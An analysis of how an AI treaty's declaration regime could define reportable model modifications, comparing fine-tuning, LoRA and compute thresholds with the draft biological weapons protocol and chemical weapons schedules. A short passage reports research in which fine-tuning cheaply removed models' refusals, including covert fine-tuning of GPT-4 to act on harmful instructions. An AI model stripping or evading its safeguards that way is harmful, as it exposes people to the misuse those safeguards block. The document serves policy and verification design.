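# Defining which changes to an AI model must be reported under a verification regime

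## What a declaration regime needs to know about a changed model

In a declaration regime, states or companies report certain activities to an outside body, which checks whether the reports are true and complete. Arms control has used such regimes for decades. States report nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and chemical facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and both bodies send inspectors. Several research groups have proposed something similar for AI. No AI treaty of this kind is in force. The international rules are drafts, and all the binding rules are domestic.

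AI models are hard to declare because they are easy to change afterwards. A large language model is a file of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who holds the file can train it further. Developers call this fine-tuning when the further training uses a smaller and narrower dataset; post-training is the wider term for all training after the large initial run. A company might declare a model in January and have forty variants of it by March, so a definition of "reportable modification" has to specify which of those variants the inspector needs to know about.

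### From the rule to the response

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that parties make declarations, a verifier then checks them, and enforcement may follow. For a changed model, it helps to split this process into five steps. First, a rule sets out the parties' obligations. Second, a trigger, such as a certain amount of computation, makes a declaration compulsory. Third, the party files the declaration. Fourth, the verifier checks it. Fifth, somebody responds if the declaration is false or missing.

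*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty text under which a party reports a covered training run before it starts, gives the verifier supervised access to the code and data, and estimates the total computation.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between false declarations, honest declarations of forbidden activity, and missing declarations. A missing declaration may concern a run on a computing cluster that is known or unknown to the verifier. They add that a sensible cheat will pick whichever route the verifier watches least well, so the regime is only as strong as its weakest check. For fine-tuning, that is probably the check for missing declarations, because fine-tuning runs use relatively little computation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect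 monitoring of known facilities to keep working as the regulated amount of computation shrinks, but conclude that finding hidden facilities becomes intractable.

The body that verifies declarations is often not the one that responds to violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA reports a suspected breach and leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council. In Iran's case, an opposition group exposed a secret, undeclared programme in 2002, the agency then inspected and found a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. For ambiguous findings about AI, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. Drafters should include the milder responses, because many discrepancies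 in a fine-tuning declaration will be clerical. An enforcement body with only one severe sanction would hesitate to use it over an error such as a wrong token count.

Drafters also need to distinguish a prohibition from a duty to report. The proposal by Scher and colleagues contains both. It bans training runs above one level of computation, requires reports and approval for runs in a band below it, and leaves smaller runs alone. A run in the middle band may be lawful, but failing to report it is a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is a ban without formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed it. Requiring a modification to be reported does not imply wrongdoing. The verifier wants the report so it can decide whether the modification matters, which is a reason to set the reporting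 threshold well below the point at which modifications become dangerous.

The other distinction is between international verification and domestic regulation. A domestic regulator deals with companies under its own law, while an international verifier deals with states, which may themselves be cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore design their checks against well-resourced governments, though they expect many of the same tools to work for domestic regulation. A state can only declare what its companies tell it, so a treaty definition needs a domestic reporting law to support it. But a definition that works for a regulator with powers over a cooperative firm may fail against a government that controls both the firm and the records.

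### How developers change a model

"Modification" covers operations that have little in common technically. The table lists the main ones and, for contrast, two changes to a model's surroundings rather than to the model itself.

| Change | What the developer does | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the whole model further on task-specific data | All can change |
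| Continued pre-training | Resumes broad training on a large body of new data | All can change |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores the model's outputs and trains it towards higher scores | Some or all change |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of added weights | The originals stay fixed; the additions alter the output |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging | They change, with no training needed |
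| Distillation | Trains a second model on the outputs of the first | The original stays as it was; another model's weights change |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision | The stored values change by rounding |
| Prompting | Changes the text the model receives | No change |
| Tool access | Connects the model to, say, a search engine | No change |

A careless definition of a reportable change could miss adapters. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains that full fine-tuning works well but is expensive for a model with tens of billions of parameters. The common alternative is an adapter method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) describes it, the developer freezes a matrix of original weights, W₀, with d_out rows and d_in columns, and trains two thin matrices, A (d_out × r) and B (r ×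 d_in), where r is a small number. The layer then behaves as if its weights were W₀ + AB, though the developer has trained only r(d_out + d_in) numbers. For a layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) calculates that LoRA with r = 4 reduces the number of trained parameters from 45,088,768 to 60,416.

Suppose a treaty requires a party to declare when it "alters the weights" of a declared model. The owner of an adapter could truthfully reply that the original file is unchanged. The owner could also add AB into W₀ and distribute an ordinary-looking model in which every number in that layer may have changed. The two versions compute the same thing, apart from rounding, so the definition should cover all the weights in use when the model runs, wherever they are stored.

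A small adapter can still be a significant change. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters can hold the essential information in datasets of the size typical in post-training, but they fall behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, in settings that resemble pre-training. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. A verifier with the before and after versions might be able to exploit that difference, but the study examined whether the two methods learn equivalent solutions and did not address inspection.

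Merging and distillation raise a different problem. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning clearly fit this definition. Simply averaging two models arguably does not, since nothing is optimised, but it still produces an undeclared model. Distillation is certainly training, but it may train a new model that shares no weights with its source. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines address this by also counting the computation spent on the original model when a version is distilled or quantised.

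Prompts and tools don't change a model's weights, and Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of development methods for that reason. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws on work by Davidson and colleagues, who measured how much extra training would produce the same improvement as various later enhancements, including prompting and tool use. On the relevant benchmark, most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. A regime that covers only changes to weights will therefore miss some real gains in capability. But it is hard to see an alternative, because users write millions of prompts and no verifier could receive a report on each. Such a regime would cover tool use only in part, since connecting a model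 to a search engine changes no weights but fine-tuning it to use the search engine well does.

### Counting the arithmetic

Most proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives the breakdown. Running a token forwards through the model costs about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, costs about 4N: half goes on carrying the error signal back through the layers and half on computing a correction for each weight.

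For a model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned once through on 10 million tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

If the developer goes through the data three times, D is 30 million and the figure triples.

The example run's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations would take about 2.4 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. This assumes each chip runs at half the 989 trillion operations per second at which Scher and colleagues rate it, which is realistic. A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer would spread the work over several and finish sooner. Baker and colleagues confine their verification methods to activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, and even a thousand chips running for two months supply about 1.4 million chip-hours. The example run also uses only about 1/2,400 of the computation at which Scher and colleagues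 would require a report. Much of the verification literature focuses on the initial training run. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they use the size of that run as a proxy and that agreements may later have to cover post-training.

An adapter run uses somewhat less compute. The original weights are frozen, so the run doesn't compute corrections for them, and one of the three 2N terms drops out. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) therefore counts 4N operations per token, plus 6 for each adapter parameter. In the worked example this gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, two thirds of the full figure. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, also gives a ratio of about 67%. The saving per token can largely disappear over a whole run if the adapter needs more training steps. When *Curriculum Learning*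 compared the methods on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, adapters of two sizes needed 1.56 and 1.13 times as many steps as full fine-tuning and used 0.95 and 0.85 times the compute. These ratios are rough because they come from single runs on one small model.

LoRA's saving in memory may matter more to a verifier, because it can allow fine-tuning on a machine that no registry of data centres would list. The *Survey on LoRA* cites a comparison on LLaMA2-7B in which full fine-tuning took about 60 gigabytes of memory and LoRA took about 23, which fits on one consumer graphics card.

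The formula gives an estimate, so a rule should allow for error. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European guidelines let developers calculate compute from either hardware use or model architecture, within a 30% margin of error. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text it will train on, which adds about 2N operations per token, including tokens in answers the developer throws away. A declaration that counts only the tokens used for training will therefore understate the compute.

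### The drafter's problem

A definition that is too wide produces more declarations than a verifier can review. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), using the platform's records up to July 2025, counts about 3.02 million links between a parent model and a fine-tuned, merged, adapted or quantised descendant. If each link meant one declaration and each declaration took an inspector ten minutes, the reading alone would occupy about 300 people for a year. The links built up over several years, so this estimate is too high for a single year, but it also leaves out all private models and any public model whose maker recorded no parent.

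Sorting harmless changes from the rest is hard. Quantisation is one of the most routine changes, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single reliable label for it on Hugging Face and had to infer it from model names and tags. Williams and colleagues point to further problems with a wide scope: small firms carry a disproportionate share of the burden, and some developers will ignore the rule if they think enforcement is unlikely.

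A definition that is too narrow misses dangerous changes, because fine-tuning can make them cheaply. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's trained refusals at low cost while largely preserving its abilities. In another experiment, Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface so that it acted on harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even benign, commonly used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, in which case the developer would have no reason to think there was anything to declare.

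Williams and colleagues want any criterion for singling out developers to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. Compute is easy to measure, but it is a much worse proxy for risk in fine-tuning than in the initial training run, since a small fine-tuning run can remove safeguards and a large one can make a harmless change, such as teaching a model Icelandic. Baker and colleagues concede that one can verify that a run stayed below some number of operations and still not know whether the rule served its purpose.

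The drafter therefore has four things to settle: the baseline, the trigger, the exemptions and the means of checking.

The baseline is the declared version against which the verifier measures a change. It could be the original release or the most recent declared version, and the choice matters because developers modify models that others have already modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models that had been modified two or more times. A merged model has at least two possible baselines.

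The trigger for reporting a change could be an amount of compute, a kind of data, a method or a measured change in behaviour. Earlier treaty drafters faced comparable choices. Chemical controls rely on structure, quantity and concentration, and a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to define reportable genetic modifications. These are only analogies for fine-tuning, but the drafting difficulty is similar enough to make them useful.

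Exemptions remove routine changes from the reporting requirement. Quantisation and fine-tuning for a narrow commercial task are obvious candidates, provided the drafter can state the exemption in terms a verifier can test. An exemption for changes that "do not increase risk" would cover most of the 3 million links above, and it would leave each developer to decide whether its own changes qualify.

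A regime's designers have to decide how verifiers will check declarations when they decide which changes trigger one. A verifier who sees only how long the chips ran can roughly test a claim about compute but cannot tell what was in the training data. A verifier who is allowed to rerun part of the training can test claims about both, but needs access to code, data and weights that companies and governments guard closely.

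## How the draft biological weapons protocol defined reportable genetic modification

For six and a half years, until 2001, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Among other things, they had to decide which genetic modifications a laboratory should report. They never reached agreement and the drafts have no legal force, but the drafts contain several rival definitions. Any parallel with fine-tuning AI models is an inference from their wording.

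### Why a ban by purpose needs separate triggers

Article I of the 1972 convention forbids states to make, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the type and the amount. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which collects daily reports on the current talks, notes that the criterion covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. A review conference of the parties confirmed in its *Final Document* that Article I also covers agents "artificially created or altered" and applies to genetic engineering. The convention can therefore ban an engineered weapon without defining genetic engineering.

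But a laboratory can't work out what to declare from a rule about purpose. The same culture of anthrax bacteria is lawful in a vaccine programme and unlawful in a weapons programme, and a government running a weapons programme would lie about it. In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate something more practical. Under its mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), the measures were to apply to all relevant facilities and activities and be "as non-intrusive as possible". The group needed triggers, meaning facts about a laboratory that a state would have to report whatever its intentions.

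Some delegations argued that defining the terms of Article I would in effect amend the Biological Weapons Convention, while others thought verification impossible without definitions. According to the Arms Control Association, the chairman's compromise defined biological weapons and permitted purposes in Article I's own words and left "biological agents" and "toxins" undefined. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) mentions a further safeguard, a paragraph limiting all the definitions to the protocol's own measures. An AI agreement that combines a broad prohibition with a reporting duty would need a similar clause, because otherwise a developer could argue that any modification too minor to report must also be lawful.

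### The triggers in the rolling text

The negotiators worked from a "rolling text", a cumulative draft with disputed wording in square brackets. The February 2000 version, reproduced in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000), defines genetic modification as a process of "arranging and manipulating nucleic acids" (DNA and RNA) to produce novel molecules, add new characteristics or modify the original ones. According to a footnote, delegations disagreed on whether the term needed a definition.

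This definition covers almost all genetic engineering, including making a harmless bacterium glow. The AI equivalent would be "any process that changes a model's weights". This breadth did little harm, because a laboratory had to report only if it also met one of the narrower triggers listed under declarations. The drafting was untidy, though. Paragraph 17 defines the term "for the purpose of paragraph 15", but the phrase "genetic modification" appears in paragraph 21 and not in paragraph 15.

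Paragraph 15 would have required each state to declare every facility that had carried out certain activities with agents or toxins on an annexed list in the previous calendar year. A laboratory would have appeared once, however many listed organisms it had modified. This would have limited the number of declarations, but inspectors would have learned where modification happened and little about what it produced. A similar rule for AI would require an annual declaration from each developer that had fine-tuned any listed model. That would produce far fewer reports than requiring one for each of the 3 million parent-and-descendant links on Hugging Face, but the verifier would have to ask for details of individual models.

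Four provisions dealt with genetic changes, and all four stood in square brackets.

| Provision | What the laboratory does | To what | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15(c), first version | Inserts a sequence coding for a virulence factor, a toxin or part of a toxin | A listed agent | None |
| 15(c), second version | Modifies nucleic acid sequences in any way | A listed agent or toxin | One of several properties changes |
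| 15(d) | Inserts a sequence coding for a virulence factor from the list, or for part of a listed toxin | Any organism | The resulting organism has disease-causing or toxic properties, which includes helping to produce the toxin |
| 21(c) | Modifies genes to enhance certain dangerous properties, or in a way that alters certain others | Any biological agent or toxin | The work takes place in a high-containment facility |

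### Reporting an act or reporting a result

The two versions of 15(c) were alternatives, separated by "OR". The first requires a laboratory to report the act of inserting a gene for a virulence factor into a listed agent, whatever the result. A virulence factor is a component that helps a pathogen cause disease. Scientists therefore know before they start whether they will have to declare the work. An inspector can compare the declaration with the laboratory's records or, given a sample, with the organism's DNA.

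This version covers only insertion, so a laboratory could make a pathogen more dangerous by deleting or altering one of its existing genes and not have to report the change under this provision. It also depends on agreement about what counts as a virulence factor, but the draft's article on definitions, which has 26 numbered paragraphs, doesn't define the term.

The second version defines modification by its result. It covers any change to sequences relating to a listed agent or toxin that alters one of several listed properties. The first two are antigenicity (how the immune system recognises the organism) and immunogenicity (how strongly it responds). A change in either could help a pathogen escape a vaccine. The list also includes "increased antibiotic resistance, stability, or toxic or disease-causing properties, or ease of production".

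This version applies regardless of technique, so it no longer leaves out deletions. But "increased" may apply to everything after it or only to antibiotic resistance. If a laboratory weakens a listed bacterium to make a vaccine strain, the reduction in disease-causing properties is reportable on the second reading. On the first it isn't, unless the bacterium's immune properties have also changed, which they may well have. The version also covers some routine work. Geneticists often insert an antibiotic-resistance gene as a marker to find the cells that have taken up new DNA, and doing this in a listed agent would be reportable.

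The bigger difficulty is that the second version names no test, no minimum size of change and no strain to measure the change against. A modification counts if it "creates or results in" the change, regardless of intent, so a laboratory might have to report an effect it never looked for, and would have a reason not to look. Fine-tuning presents the same problem, since an honest developer can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. There are additional reasons to doubt that anyone could verify such a condition for a learned system.

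The first version is clearly the better reporting rule, because both the laboratory and the inspector can apply it, but the second is closer to what a treaty is meant to prevent. Provision 15(d) combines the two approaches and deals with a case that neither version of 15(c) obviously covers, in which someone moves a dangerous gene from a listed organism into an unlisted one, such as an ordinary laboratory bacterium. Distillation is similar, because the model that changes is not the original. A trigger limited to changes in listed models would miss it, just as one limited to changes in listed pathogens would miss the bacterium.

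Provision 21(c) adds a test of purpose for modification "to enhance" pathogenicity, virulence, stability, or resistance to antibiotics or disinfection. On a natural reading, this makes a failed attempt reportable but not an accidental enhancement. The rest of the provision depends on whether the work altered the range of hosts, the route of infection or the ease of diagnosis. The provision covers unlisted organisms, but only if the work takes place under high biological containment, so a laboratory could avoid reporting by working in a less secure room, at greater risk to its staff.

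### Brackets and exclusions

Neither version of 15(c) contains an exclusion, sets a minimum quantity, or requires a particular kind of laboratory, but two other passages limit its scope.

A bracketed phrase in the opening words of paragraph 15 would have limited the whole paragraph to "pathogenic strains of" listed agents. This would have exempted laboratories that handle only harmless strains. But if a scientist started with a harmless strain and restored its virulence, the rule would not cover the work until the strain became pathogenic. An AI reporting rule limited to changes in "dangerous models" would have the same problem, because the change of most interest may be the one that makes a model dangerous.

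The other was paragraph 16, which also came in two versions. The first exempted a facility that worked with listed agents only for purposes such as diagnosis, medical treatment, "prophylactic activities", food and water testing, or testing the efficacy of vaccines. Further bracketed text would have added detection and identification, and work on pesticides. Because of the word "only", a single activity outside the list would end the exemption. But the exemption also depended on purpose, which the triggers were supposed to avoid. A laboratory that altered a listed agent while developing a vaccine could claim that this was a prophylactic activity, and the inspector would again have to assess motives.

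The alternative version exempted diagnostic facilities, which the draft defined as those that test only samples, to diagnose infection or poisoning or to look for contamination. A laboratory that modified organisms would fall outside that definition whatever its reasons. This is a much safer template for an AI exemption, because a verifier can test whether a developer only runs models and never trains them, but not whether it trains them for beneficial purposes.

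### The dispute over quantities

The draft also contained a bracketed section on quantity thresholds. One proposal set two thresholds for the amount of each listed agent stored at a biodefence facility. If a facility exceeded the lower one, the state would answer yes to a question in its annual declaration. The upper one was the most a facility could store, and inspectors would check compliance on site. Material for day-to-day work and for making medical, veterinary and agricultural preparations did not count. The group had not yet settled the figures. A rival proposal would have required immediate notification whenever a facility's stock of an agent exceeded a set level.

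A long footnote records the objections. Opponents said that nobody can define a peaceful quantity without knowing the circumstances of its use, that a state could hide offensive work beneath a threshold meant for defence, and that even a small amount could violate the convention if the purpose was hostile. They also pointed out that microorganisms reproduce, so a facility holding a permitted amount could exceed the limit within hours. A bacterium that divides every half hour, for example, multiplies about a thousandfold in five hours, so an inspector who weighed the stock in the morning would know little about its size that evening.

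Supporters replied that thresholds are essential to effective verification and do not change the scope of Article I. They noted that the group's mandate expressly mentioned "threshold quantities", which refutes the separate complaint that thresholds lay outside the mandate. The reply in the footnote does not address reproduction.

Copying model weights is even faster than growing bacteria, so a limit on the number of copies would face the same objection. A limit on training compute mostly avoids it, because operations already performed don't multiply by themselves. The objection about circumstances still applies, because the amount of compute used in a fine-tuning run doesn't show what the run was for.

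### What the composite text kept

On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a "composite text" that replaced the brackets with his own compromises. It was 218 pages long, compared with 343 for the rolling text, according to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, the US government's information service.

Quantity thresholds remained, but in a much weaker form. According to Pearson and colleagues, they applied only to biodefence facilities, which would report, in ranges, the total amount of biological material present during the previous year. Quantity had become one item in a declaration the facility already had to make.

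The rolling text contained a bracketed proposal to declare every high-containment facility except purely diagnostic and medical ones. Tóth's version required declaration only if a high-containment facility exceeded 100 square metres and had also produced vaccines, done certain other specified production, or genetically modified a listed agent or toxin.

This trigger combines a physical condition with an activity, and the two require different evidence. An inspector can measure floor area, and can check for high containment nearly as easily because the rolling text described it partly by its equipment, such as negative air pressure and filters on the exhaust air. To establish whether staff modified a listed agent, the inspector would need records, interviews or samples, which is harder. The physical condition reduces the number of sites where inspectors have to check for modification, and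 the activity condition then excludes large laboratories that don't modify listed agents.

The 100-square-metre limit was a weak test because floor area has little to do with the danger of a genetic modification. Pearson and colleagues welcomed the limit as a way to exclude facilities of very little relevance. That seems right for production, which needs space, but a small team can alter a pathogen in a small room. A separate trigger offered some protection. It required a declaration of work with listed agents if the work involved specified production, certain kinds of aerosol work or, in Pearson and colleagues' summary, "certain forms of genetic engineering". Their summary doesn't show whether the wording based on acts or the wording based on results prevailed.

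An equivalent rule for AI could require a declaration from any data centre that has more than a certain number of chips and in which somebody has fine-tuned a listed model. The verifier could count the chips and then examine the training logs. But the chip threshold would miss small adapters, which developers can train on one consumer graphics card, so the rule would also need a provision that applied to facilities of any size.

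### The American rejection and the case for the text

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States would not support the composite text, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger report that the negotiations then collapsed. The Acronym Institute reports that delegates were shocked that Washington had also rejected the idea of a legally binding protocol.

In his statement, which USINFO printed in full, Mahley first criticised how facilities would be selected. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. Any list of declared sites would therefore be an "almost randomly-selected" part of the whole. Inspectors would visit only a sample of those sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He added that the exclusions would let a state hide substantial work in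 facilities it did not have to declare. He did not think broader declarations would solve the problem, because they would expose sensitive biodefence work. Inspectors might also learn commercial secrets, even from the layout of a production line.

He also rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and economics confines their production to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could be diverted to weapons work, so finding an undeclared one does not prove a violation. The data centres that train the largest AI models resemble chemical plants because they are few, expensive and hard to disguise, but fine-tuning is much more like biology.

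While the talks were still open, Pearson and colleagues, who worked on the convention at the University of Bradford and the London School of Economics, had argued that the triggers focused on the most relevant facilities and activities, and that the protocol would build confidence over time. The text allowed up to 120 visits a year, with half to three quarters going to randomly selected declared facilities. If a state appeared to have left out a facility, other states could seek clarification, and the head of the new organisation could ask for the missing declaration. A state more than a year late with its initial declarations would lose access to other states' declarations.

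Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would catch or deter a determined cheat, while the Bradford authors judged it by whether it would leave states better informed than the convention alone. Mahley was right about exclusions, because anyone who reads the definition can see which facilities fall outside it, and a government with something to hide would put the work there. But "almost randomly-selected" is an exaggeration, since the criteria picked out high containment, listed agents and large fermenters. The Bradford authors are more convincing on the value of partial information, especially as the alternative was to have no mandatory declarations at all. However, the text gave the visited state the final say over access inside a facility, so random visits seem unlikely to have uncovered much.

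Other delegations were also obstacles, not just Washington. Mahley quoted demands they had made that same week to remove the references to confidential business information and to dissolve parallel export controls once the protocol was in force.

### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that this decision did not replace or change the 1994 mandate, so the Ad Hoc Group's instructions formally remain in force. The new group has a wider mandate, with compliance and verification as one of seven topics, and it has not taken up the old protocol's triggers.

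The BWC Working Group has recently made quick progress on the wording of its report. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal talks, by the end of the August 2026 session. They had formally agreed almost all of the passage on what future verification talks might cover. Such agreement is provisional, though, and lapses if the whole report fails. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) lists the remaining meetings as a final session on 7–11 December, a meeting of the states parties on 14–16 December, and a review conference in 2027. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions.

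Even success in December would not define reportable modification. The draft would have the review conference create another group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification. At the February session, delegates still disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. CBW Events reports that the United States wanted to confine the discussion to Articles I and II, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed to recent reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. The general purpose criterion already covers such a virus, but a reporting trigger based on a list of known agents would not cover it until somebody added it to the list.

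## How chemical controls use structure, quantity and concentration

Unlike the biological protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has agreed triggers, yearly declarations and inspectors who check them. It rests on the same general purpose criterion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, which carries the treaty into US law, defines a toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

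The convention adds lists of chemicals for declarations. The *Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) states that these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They determine who has to report and where inspectors go. Whether a plant must report depends on the structure of a molecule, the amount the plant handles in a year and the concentration in a mixture, all of which a chemist can measure. The parallels with model weights are again inferences from the wording of the rules.

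### Three lists and a catch-all

The annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments assess danger only when they add a chemical to a schedule. After that, a company only has to check whether the chemicals it makes are listed.

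The convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds, mostly as amounts per calendar year. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. A star marks the part A chemicals that have stricter limits.

| What the site handles | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Always, except for laboratories making under 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Every declared facility |
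| Schedule 2A, starred | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, in total | Over 200 tonnes | Any declared site |
| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The laboratory exemption depends partly on purpose. A laboratory that makes one gram for medical research need not declare it, but one that makes the same amount to test gas masks must, because that purpose counts as protective. Exempt laboratories are also free from verification, so no routine inspection checks their stated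 purpose or amount. A small drafting slip leaves a laboratory making exactly 100 g for medical research in neither class, because the exemption covers "less than" 100 g and the next class starts at "more than" 100 g.

Schedule 1 also contains the convention's closest equivalent to a reportable modification. When a state declares a facility, it files a technical description, and for its main production facility it adds an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. It must give 180 days' notice of planned changes to what it has declared, and its annual declarations must list changes made since. Inspectors can check these changes because the baseline is on file. An AI agreement could also require a filed baseline, but it could hardly require 180 days' notice, since a fine-tuning run may take an afternoon.

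For Schedule 2, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* counts production, processing and consumption in any of the past three years or the coming one, so a plant can't escape the rules by stopping for a year. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) states that the declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. The OPCW therefore has a list of plants that might later reach the inspection threshold, without having to visit them. This arrangement doesn't depend on chemistry, so an AI regime could use it by setting one compute threshold for reports and another ten times higher for inspections.

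The rules for Schedule 3 are lighter than those for Schedule 2. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, only production counts, and companies report it in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice instead of 48, and normally stay no more than 24 hours instead of 96.

The last two rows of the table are a catch-all for plants that make chemicals not listed on any schedule. The UK government (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because their production capabilities are versatile. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold, presumably because classic nerve and blister agents contain these elements. The trigger is therefore close to a measure of what a plant could do, much as a chip count is for a data centre. The US Chemical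 Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* excludes sites that "exclusively" produce explosives or hydrocarbons, so an oil refinery loses the exclusion if it starts synthesising something else.

Inspectors reach few of these sites. The annex caps the combined number of yearly inspections under Schedule 3 and the catch-all at three plus 5 per cent of the sites a state has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and a state with 1,000 at most 20, or 2 per cent of its sites. One state can also request a challenge inspection of another to look for activity that the routine system misses. According to Wasil and colleagues, a challenge inspection can start within 12 hours of notification, and the inspected state cannot refuse it.

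### Families of molecules

The schedules list many chemicals as families, each with a fixed core and a specified set of attachments, because a chemist could otherwise swap a side chain and get an unlisted chemical with much the same effect. Where an entry lists alkyl groups (chains or rings of carbon and hydrogen), the annex treats every possible combination as listed unless it expressly exempts one. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the convention, describes one of the wider families, one in Schedule 2 defined by a single bond between carbon and phosphorus, whatever the rest of the molecule looks like.

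Even so, the lists omitted the Novichok class of nerve agents for two decades. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, years before the convention entered into force. In March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the chemical was unscheduled and that a second exposure nearby that June led to a death.

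The general purpose criterion had always made it illegal to use Novichok agents as weapons, but the reporting rules had a gap. The catch-all reporting rule covered the agents because they contain phosphorus and fluorine, yet it applied only to plants making more than 30 tonnes a year, far more than an assassination requires.

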